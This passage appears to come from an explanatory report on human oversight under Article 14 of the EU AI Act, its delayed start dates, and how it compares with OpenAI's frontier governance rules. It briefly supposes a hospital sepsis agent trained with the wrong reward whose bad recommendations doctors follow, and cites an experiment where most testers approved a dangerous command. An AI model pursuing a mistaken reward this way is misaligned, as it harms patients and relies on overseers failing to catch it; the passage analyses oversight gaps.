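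The European Union's AI Act makes some human oversight a legal duty, unlike OpenAI's rules, which the company can change. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them that summer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A sepsis agent sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later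 date.

A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, so Article 14 might not have applied to the GPT-4o update even if the article had been in force. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the EU's code of practice for such models and a Californian law on frontier AI.

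OpenAI's rules govern when a model may move from training to wider use, and they also apply to research models that the public never sees. Article 14 covers what people can do once a system is in use. A hospital's doctors could have every power Article 14 requires and still follow an agent with the wrong reward, because an override helps only when someone notices that a recommendation is bad.

The article also sets no minimum for how often overseers must succeed. All the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment could have refused the dangerous command, but most did not. A provider would need to test its own overseers with planted errors to know whether they do better.
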